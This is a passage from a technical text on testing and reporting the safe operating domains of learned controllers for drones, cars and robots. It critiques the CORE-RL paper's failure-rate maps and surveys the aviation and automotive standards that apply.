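When an alarm is genuine, the machine needs a safe fallback. A drone can slow down, switch to a simpler controller or land, and a vehicle can pull over or hand control to a person who has time to take it. The fallback has to work in conditions just outside the domain, because that is where the machine will use it. For example, a drone that makes an emergency landing because its position sensor is faulty has to be able to land without that sensor.

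The alarm also has to go off before the machine reaches the boundary. Suppose a drone is safe in winds up to 10 metres per second, the wind can rise by 1 metre per second each minute, and landing takes two minutes. The alarm limit should then be no higher than 8 metres per second.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a stricter sequence for automated laboratories, in which the system simulates each operation and checks it against the domain's limits before the equipment carries it out. If anything fails, the system aborts, rolls back and logs the attempt. Rolling back works better for an instrument reservation than for a chemical that has already reacted or a drone already in the air.

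Driver-assistance systems without effective limits on where they operate can contribute to fatal crashes. In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 using the Autopilot driver-assistance system drove under a semitrailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2020 report named the driver's inattention and the truck driver's failure to yield as causes. It also listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, because drivers could use it on a road with crossing traffic. The board had asked six carmakers to add such limits after a similar crash in 2016.

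The second case concerns sensing. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. The investigation followed four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. A rule based on road type would not have caught this problem, because visibility can drop within seconds on a road that is otherwise inside the domain.

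### When to redo the map

Some changes move the machine to another point on a map that is still valid. Others make the map itself wrong.

| Change | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wear or a new payload that the axes describe | The machine moves on the map | Measure again and check the margin |
| New policy weights, or new timing or filtering in the control loop | The boundary may move | Redo the map |
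| A change that no axis describes, such as a parcel on a cable | The map does not cover it | Add an axis and test it |
| New tasks or harsher starting states | Failure rates change everywhere | Run new episodes with the new starts |
| A different cost budget or failure threshold | The verdicts change | Recompute them from stored episodes |

Sinha and colleagues expect engineers to keep retraining learned components throughout a robot's working life, so the case in the second row will come up often. The old map can still reduce the work by showing where to concentrate tests. Luo and colleagues also suggest using records from an earlier version of a policy in place of simulated results. If the old and new versions nearly always succeed and fail on the same runs, engineers can correct the old failure rate with a few paired runs. The two versions are likely to agree least where the update was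 meant to change the behaviour, so those conditions need separate, full tests.

Results from service provide a final trigger. If the map predicts a 2% failure rate and a fleet fails six times in its next 100 missions, something has probably changed, because a true rate of 2% produces six or more failures only 1.5% of the time. An operator who checks after every mission should use a confidence sequence instead of this fixed-sample calculation. After an alarm, the operator should first measure the machines again. If they are still well inside the domain, the fault is more likely in the simulator or the list of axes, and the operator should restrict the declared domain until new tests explain the failures.

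## Reporting a map and judging one

The buyers, operators and regulators who rely on a domain map have rarely run the tests themselves. They usually see only the report and have to judge from it whether a particular machine will be safe. *CORE-RL* gives failure rates for every policy under every disturbance tested, so a reader can check its text and figures against the numbers. This check reveals several problems that a more complete report would have avoided.

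### The point robot's domain

The TRPO-Lagrangian policy for the point robot has the simplest map. The table gives upper bounds on its failure probability under Gaussian noise. The bounds hold for all nine conditions together with 90% confidence. The threshold is 5%.

| Actuator noise | Sensor noise 0 | Sensor noise 0.05 | Sensor noise 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 40.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.05 | 3.5% | 40.8% | 68.4% |
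| 0.10 | 3.4% | 40.7% | 69.2% |

The policy passes with perfect sensors and fails everywhere else. Actuator noise had no visible effect even at 0.10, the highest level tested, so the tests did not find the limit on that axis.

Strictly speaking, the demonstrated domain consists of three points, all with perfect sensors, which no real robot has. A robot with the earlier example's position sensor noise of 0.0015 lies between the first two columns, where nobody ran an episode. Another 1,000 episodes at that noise level would probably settle whether it belongs in the domain. The test allows 40 failures, so a policy that still failed 2.9% of the time would pass about 98% of the time. GS and colleagues instead ran 60,000 episodes of this policy at sensor noise of 0.05 and 0.10, far outside its safe domain.

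The tolerance for actuator noise does not carry over to other machines. On the ant task, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed in 0.8% of episodes without noise, 13% with actuator noise of 0.05 and 36% with 0.10.

### Verdicts that depend on luck

The car's TRPO-Lagrangian policy has a failure rate just under 5%, and passing and failing settings are interspersed on its maps. It failed the test without noise but passed with actuator noise of 0.05 and 0.10, almost certainly by chance. Under uniform actuator noise of 0.10, it failed in 451 of 10,000 episodes, one too many to pass. When GS and colleagues drew new physical parameters for every episode, the policy passed at a randomization level of 0.25 but failed at 0, 0.10 and 0.50.

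A reader can test whether chance explains such a pattern. On the car's map for what GS and colleagues call adversarial noise, the nine conditions produced between 443 and 482 failures each, with an average of 465. If the true failure rate were 4.65% in every condition, the counts would typically differ from their average by about 21. They differed by about 15, so there is no sign that the noise had any effect. A condition passes if it has at most 450 failures, which would happen about a quarter of the time at this failure rate. Two of the nine conditions passed, about as many as chance alone would produce.

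The most useful claim from this map would be about the average failure rate over the nine conditions. If the runs were independent, 4,185 failures in 90,000 episodes put that rate below 4.8%, with 90% confidence. An evaluator who expects a controller to be this close to the threshold should plan from the start to report the average, because the pattern of passes and failures across conditions would change if someone repeated the tests.

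### Where the text and the tables disagree

GS and colleagues write that the same car policy "is not reliable under delay perturbations". They tested four delays, each with three levels of actuator noise, and the policy passed in seven of the 12 settings. The table shows the total failures at each delay. The rewards are from the runs without actuator noise.

| Delay in steps | Settings passed | Failures in 30,000 episodes | Failure rate | Mean reward |
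|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 3 | 1,401 | 4.7% | 23.4 |
| 1 | 1 of 3 | 1,325 | 4.4% | 23.0 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 1,255 | 4.2% | 21.9 |
| 5 | 3 of 3 | 1,241 | 4.1% | 18.6 |

The statement about delay refers to a plot of rewards, and the mean reward did drop by a fifth at the longest delay. But the failure rate also fell, from 4.7% to 4.1%. That drop is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The trend is clearer for plain PPO, which exceeded its safety budget in 19.5% of episodes without delay and 12.4% with a delay of five steps. A delayed car may make slower progress and so pass fewer hazards.

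A buyer could conclude from these numbers that a delay of up to five steps somewhat reduces this policy's performance but does not make it fail more often. But the buyer could not compare five steps with the delay of a real car, because GS and colleagues do not give the length of a step in milliseconds.

They also average the nine upper bounds in each map and mark the average as a pass or a fail. The next table compares this result for the TRPO-Lagrangian policies with the number of conditions that pass at three thresholds.

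| Task and noise | Average bound | Verdict on the average at 5% | Conditions passing at 2.5% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, Gaussian | 0.677 | Fail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ant, uniform | 0.640 | Fail | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ant, adversarial | 0.032 | Pass | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Car, Gaussian | 0.550 | Fail | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Car, uniform | 0.470 | Fail | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Car, adversarial | 0.052 | Fail | 0 | 2 | 9 |
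| Point robot, Gaussian | 0.375 | Fail | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Point robot, uniform | 0.263 | Fail | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Point robot, adversarial | 0.033 | Pass | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The point robot fails on average under Gaussian noise but passes in three conditions, and the ant passes on average under adversarial noise but fails in two. The average of the bounds limits a machine's average failure rate only if the machine spends equal time in each of the nine conditions, which few machines do. The number of passing conditions is also a poor measure of the domain's size, because an evaluator can raise it by adding more points near the nominal condition.

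The Hoeffding bound limits only the mean reward, and single episodes can score far lower, although GS and colleagues describe it as the minimum reward the agent would receive.

Average costs are misleading in a similar way. In all the published cost tables for the TRPO-Lagrangian policies, the upper bound on the mean cost per episode is below 64, and the budget is 100. With Gaussian sensor noise of 0.05, the car's mean cost was 37, yet 14% of episodes went over budget.

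### Noise levels and layouts without units

The most puzzling result is that the adversarial noise had so little effect. The table gives failure rates for the TRPO-Lagrangian policies with noise on the sensors only.

| Task | Gaussian, 0.05 | Uniform, 0.05 | Adversarial, 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 92.0% | 91.2% | 3.1% |
| Car | 74.1% | 56.2% | 4.7% |
| Point robot | 38.9% | 25.2% | 2.9% |

Either the attack was weak or the levels are on different scales, as explained in the section on modelling disturbances. The paper's wording makes different scales plausible. GS and colleagues call the Gaussian and uniform noise "range-scaled", but say only that the adversarial errors stay within 0.06 for each observation component. If that limit is in the signal's own units, an error of 0.06 on a reading with a range of 20 is 0.3% of the range, while Gaussian noise at 0.05 has a typical error of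 5% of the range. They also normalized the observations during training, so the limit might refer to normalized values.

In their paper, GS and colleagues do not say which of these is right, list the range of any signal, or explain how the attack chooses its errors. They link to their code, but a buyer should not have to read code to find the units of a safety limit.

The size of the domain depends on the scale. The ant's TRPO-Lagrangian policy passes in seven of nine conditions under adversarial noise but in only one under Gaussian noise. A figure in the paper shows the ant's safe domain as a green area. Its caption mentions both adversarial perturbations and Gaussian certificates, but the numbers fit the adversarial map. A reader who took it for a Gaussian map would overestimate the ant's tolerance for sensor noise.

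Kaakai and colleagues use the term *inlier* for a data point that ends up inside the domain because of a data-handling error, such as the wrong units, and is difficult to tell apart from genuine data. A buyer who converted a noisy sensor's data sheet to the wrong scale would place the machine inside the safe domain in the same way, and the map would not show the error.

Verbal labels cause similar trouble. GS and colleagues tested the car in scene layouts they call nominal, mild and hard. The table gives the failure rates without noise.

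| Policy | Nominal | Mild | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 19.5% | 90.9% | 68.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.7% | 62.9% | 49.3% |
| TRPO | 19.7% | 94.6% | 67.4% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4.6% | 18.9% | 15.8% |

All four policies did worse in the mild layout than in the hard one. The labels may be swapped, or whatever makes a layout "hard" may make it easier for these policies. A reader cannot tell which, because the paper does not define either layout. Giving the number of obstacles and the distances between them would have been enough to define both.

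The layout results still matter for the car's other maps. Changing the scene tripled or quadrupled even the best policy's failure rate, more than any tested change in mass, friction or delay did. A domain that lists only noise and physics would leave out the condition that, after sensor noise, most affects this policy's safety.

### Failure rates that fall as conditions get worse

A combined failure rate can fall under noise even if the controller is no better. The next table shows results for the ant with no noise and with Gaussian sensor noise of 0.05.

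| Policy | Task not done | Budget exceeded | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no noise | 15.6% | 97.5% | 99.1% |
| PPO, sensor noise | 85.7% | 0.0% | 85.7% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, no noise | 1.6% | 79.7% | 80.9% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, sensor noise | 62.6% | 0.0% | 62.6% |

With noisy sensors, the policies stopped doing the task, as plain TRPO did earlier, so the last column alone could mislead a reader into thinking that the noise makes the ant safer. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy's mean reward fell from 2,863 to −52, while its mean cost fell from 30 to less than 3. The published tables do not include episode lengths, which would show whether the ant fell over at once or stood still.

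The same thing happened to PPO on the car task. In the mild layout, uniform sensor noise of 0.05 lowered the combined failure rate from 91% to 70%. Violations of the safety budget fell from 91% to 14%, while failures to do the task rose from 0% to 62%.

The same change in physics can also help one policy and hurt another. When GS and colleagues raised the car's friction from 0.75 to 1.25 times normal, PPO-Lagrangian's failure rate fell from about 18% to 11%, while plain PPO's rose from 18–19% to 21–22%. Normal friction was therefore not the easiest setting for either policy. An evaluator who tested only lower friction, assuming that slippery floors are the danger, would have missed that PPO gets worse as friction rises.

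### What the report should contain

Most of these problems occur because the report leaves something out. The table lists what an evaluator should record, with an example for each item of what a reader can't work out if it is missing.

| Item | What to record | Example from *CORE-RL* |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Version, training seed, dates of the tests | Each map describes one trained network, not the algorithm |
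| Failure | Rule for completing the task, cost budget, threshold and the reason for each | A budget of 100 where training aimed at an average of 25 |
| Disturbances | Type, physical units, range of each signal, how often the value changes | Adversarial noise of 0.06 that may be milder than Gaussian noise of 0.05 |
| Candidate range | Limits on each axis and where they came from | Actuator noise that stops at 0.10, before the point robot starts to fail |
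| Starting states | Their distribution, and the layout of the scene | Undefined "mild" and "hard" layouts |
| Episodes | Number per condition, stopping rule, any reuse of runs | Identical results in several tables |
| Correction | Method, and the number of claims it covers | Three different bounds for the same 460 failures |
| Raw counts | Each kind of failure separately, for every condition | The ant that appears safer with noisy sensors |
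| Gaps | Levels and combinations that nobody tested | Delay combined with sensor noise |

The entry for the policy needs more than a name if the vendor runs it as a remote service, because the vendor can change it without telling anyone. One precaution is to store a few thousand observations from the tests and the actions the policy returned. The buyer can then resend these observations at delivery and after every update. If the policy has no memory and no randomness, any difference in the actions means the controller has changed and the map may no longer apply. Matching actions are weaker evidence that the controller is unchanged, since a change could affect only observations outside the set.

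A reader can easily miss that several tables report the same runs. On the car task, the tables for uniform noise, delay and layout give identical failure rates for the conditions they share, such as 4.51% with actuator noise of 0.10. They evidently report the same episodes, so the second and third tables do not confirm the first. The match also shows that the actuator noise in the delay and layout tests was uniform, which the descriptions of those tests omit. The upper bound for a shared condition still differs between maps because the correction depends on the number of conditions. The car's 460 failures without noise give an upper bound of 5.10% in a map of nine conditions, 5.13% in one of 12 and 5.14% in one of 15.

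With raw counts, a reader can redo the calculation for another threshold, correction or combination of claims. GS and colleagues give failure rates to four decimal places for 10,000 episodes, so anyone can recover the counts, which made the checks above possible. For cost budgets other than 100, however, they give only the average bound over nine conditions. A customer who needs a budget of 50 for the ant under adversarial noise would therefore need the total cost of every episode to tell whether any of the nine conditions passes.

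The report should print the bound next to each verdict. Google's *RLiable* (2021), a set of tools for evaluating reinforcement learning, recommends confidence intervals over significance tests because people widely misinterpret results that are only "significant" or "not significant". A map that shows only passes and failures has the same problem. The car's bound of 5.1% and the ant's of 92.6% both count as failures, but the first calls for more episodes and the second for a better controller. RLiable's intervals describe how a benchmark score would vary if someone repeated the runs, which is useful for comparing algorithms, but a buyer needs a bound on the failure rate of the one policy on offer.

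A report should state its limits in terms the operator can check. Dario and colleagues point out that limits on a whole system, such as its position or the weather, do not always correspond to limits on the inputs to a learned component, such as the brightness of an image. A dispatcher who is given only the permitted brightness cannot tell whether tonight's fog is inside the domain, and engineers who are given only the permitted weather have no number for the runtime monitor to check the camera image against. Where both matter, the report should give both limits and the evidence that connects them.

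Evaluators are most likely to leave out the list of gaps. GS and colleagues tested changes in delay, physics and layout only on the car. They tested different fixed values of mass and friction without noise, and combined delay with actuator noise but not sensor noise. These gaps are not faults in the tests, but a reader who sees a noise map beside a delay map may assume that the controller tolerates both disturbances at once.

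### Heat maps, contours, tables and data files

A heat map, which colours each tested condition by its failure rate, is the quickest way to show where a controller gets worse, but it shows the boundary poorly. On a colour scale from 0 to 100%, bounds of 4.9% and 5.1% look the same, although they lead to opposite verdicts at a 5% threshold. The evaluator can fix this by using one colour for conditions that pass, another for those whose observed failure rate is below the threshold but whose bound is not, and a third for the rest. Printing the number of failures in each cell also lets the reader see which verdicts are close. Untested cells should stay blank.

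A contour plot draws the boundary as a line, which looks more precise than the data may allow. Plotting software usually places the line by assuming that values change steadily between neighbouring grid points. For the point robot with no actuator noise, the upper bound is 3.28% with perfect sensors and 40.01% at sensor noise of 0.05, so the line for 5% would cross the axis at

$$0.05 \times \frac{0.0500 - 0.0328}{0.4001 - 0.0328} \approx 0.0023$$

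If the software used the observed failure rates instead of the bounds, the line would cross at about 0.0030. Neither number comes from a test. Contours work better for a surrogate model with many tests near the boundary, as long as the plot also shows the model's uncertainty. On a coarse grid, it is better to plot only the tested points.

Heat maps and contours also show only two axes at a time. Five axes need ten pictures, each with the other three disturbances at their nominal values. On a grid with five levels per axis, including the nominal one, the ten pictures show 181 of the 3,125 conditions, or about 6%. They leave out every combination of three or more disturbances. A report that uses these pictures should also list the worst combinations the evaluator found, including any that the pictures leave out.

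Tables keep the exact numbers and suit maps of a few dozen conditions. For larger maps, a data file is the only practical format, with tables and pictures as summaries. The example entry below uses the published results for the car's TRPO-Lagrangian policy with actuator noise of 0.05, and `null` marks information missing from the paper.

```json
{
  "policy": {
    "name": "TRPO-Lagrangian, SafetyCarGoal1-v0",
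    "training_seed": 0,
    "file_hash": null
  },
  "failure": {
    "rule": "task not completed, or total cost above 100",
    "threshold": 0.05
  },
  "condition": {
    "sensor_noise": 0,
    "actuator_noise": {
      "type": "gaussian",
      "level": 0.05,
      "unit": "share of range",
      "signal_range": null
    },
    "delay_steps": 0,
    "step_length_ms": null
  },
  "starting_states": null,
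  "episodes": 10000,
  "failures": {"task": 161, "budget": 288, "both": 5, "either": 444},
  "bound": {
    "method": "Clopper-Pearson, one-sided",
    "overall_confidence": 0.90,
    "correction": "Bonferroni, 9 conditions",
    "upper": 0.0493
  },
  "verdict": "pass"
}
```

The file hash is a short code computed from the policy's file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An explicit `null` is better than leaving the field out, because a program can refuse an entry that lacks something the buyer needs, in this case the signal range, until the vendor or the evaluator supplies it. A program can also compare a machine's measured noise and delay with all the entries, recompute every bound for a different threshold, and list the combinations that have no entry.

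Engineers already have machine-readable formats for declared domains. Kaakai and colleagues cite earlier work on a language for road vehicles that uses structured sentences, which both people and software can read. A demonstrated domain needs the same description of conditions, plus the counts and bounds that support each claim.

### What standards and rules ask for

The documentation of learned components has received the most detailed attention in aviation, but most of the relevant documents were still drafts or proposals in late 2026. The list below also includes a standard for autonomous products and a European regulation for road vehicles.

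| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance on machine learning that assists or cooperates with people | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposed on 10 November 2025 |
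| ED-324/ARP6983 | Development and assurance of aircraft systems with machine learning | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Third edition, March 2023 |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Approval of automated driving systems | In force since September 2022 |

EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference of aviation authorities lists questions that an authority can ask an applicant. What are the boundaries of the intended operational domain? What should people not use the system for? Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how does it connect to the safety assessment? A domain map can answer much of this if it separates conditions in which the controller failed from conditions that nobody tested. EASA also suggests asking which evidence the authority can review directly and which needs an independent assessment. If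 the controller is sealed, an independent laboratory may have to run the tests.

EASA says the amount of evidence should match the risk and how far people rely on the system. A delivery drone that flies with little or no human intervention would belong to the agency's Level 3, advanced automation, which EASA first covers in the proposed Issue 03, the last concept paper in its current plan. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that the agency leaves the choice of tools and processes to the developer. Two applicants could therefore submit very different maps.

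Binding rules are further away. NPA 2025-07, EASA's proposal in response to the European Union's AI Act, sets out general specifications. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add this framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In its terms for this work, EASA lists manufacturers of unmanned aircraft among those affected.

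ED-324, which SAE International publishes as ARP6983, will be the industry's own standard. EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation electronics, opened the draft to comments in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). A presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE that month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for the standard. The target has since moved to the end of December 2026, according to the page of EUROCAE's working group, *WG-114*. The page also lists a separate report on reinforcement learning, including the gaps ED-324 leaves in that area, with a target of June 2027. A team that wants to certify a controller trained by reinforcement learning will therefore have to wait for guidance on how the standard applies to it.

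Kaakai and colleagues describe their account of operating domains as one of the cornerstones of ED-324. Their scheme also separates *edge cases*, in which exactly one parameter is at its limit, from points at the corners of the domain. A learned model has to behave correctly at both. An evaluator can mark which tested conditions lie on the edges and corners of the declared domain and report their results separately.

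A failure-rate map is an unfamiliar kind of evidence for aviation software. Pai explains that the guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for conventional software and instead require a rigorous development process, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. For learned components, Pai expects regulators to ask for both failure probabilities and a rigorous process. But current guidance does not explain how to derive a requirement on a learned component from the system's tolerable failure rate. Readers cannot look up the right value of $p^*$ in a standard, so the evaluator has to show the derivation in the report.

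UL 4600 covers autonomous products more broadly, including driverless cars. It requires the developer to provide a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe for its intended use. It does not set a pass mark or a permitted failure rate. A domain map could support one claim in the safety case, for example that the controller tolerates the sensor noise expected over the vehicle's life. The developer would have to argue separately that the estimate of expected noise is right and that the vehicle detects when the noise exceeds it.

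Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 requires manufacturers to describe the operational design domain of a fully automated driving system when they apply for approval, and to report on the system's safety once it is in use. California also requires companies to state the operational design domain when they apply for a permit to run vehicles without a driver. Neither prescribes a grid of noise levels, delays and masses for testing the learned controller. A manufacturer can describe the weather, roads and speeds it designed the vehicle for without publishing a failure rate for any of them, so a buyer who wants a demonstrated domain has to ask for it in the contract.
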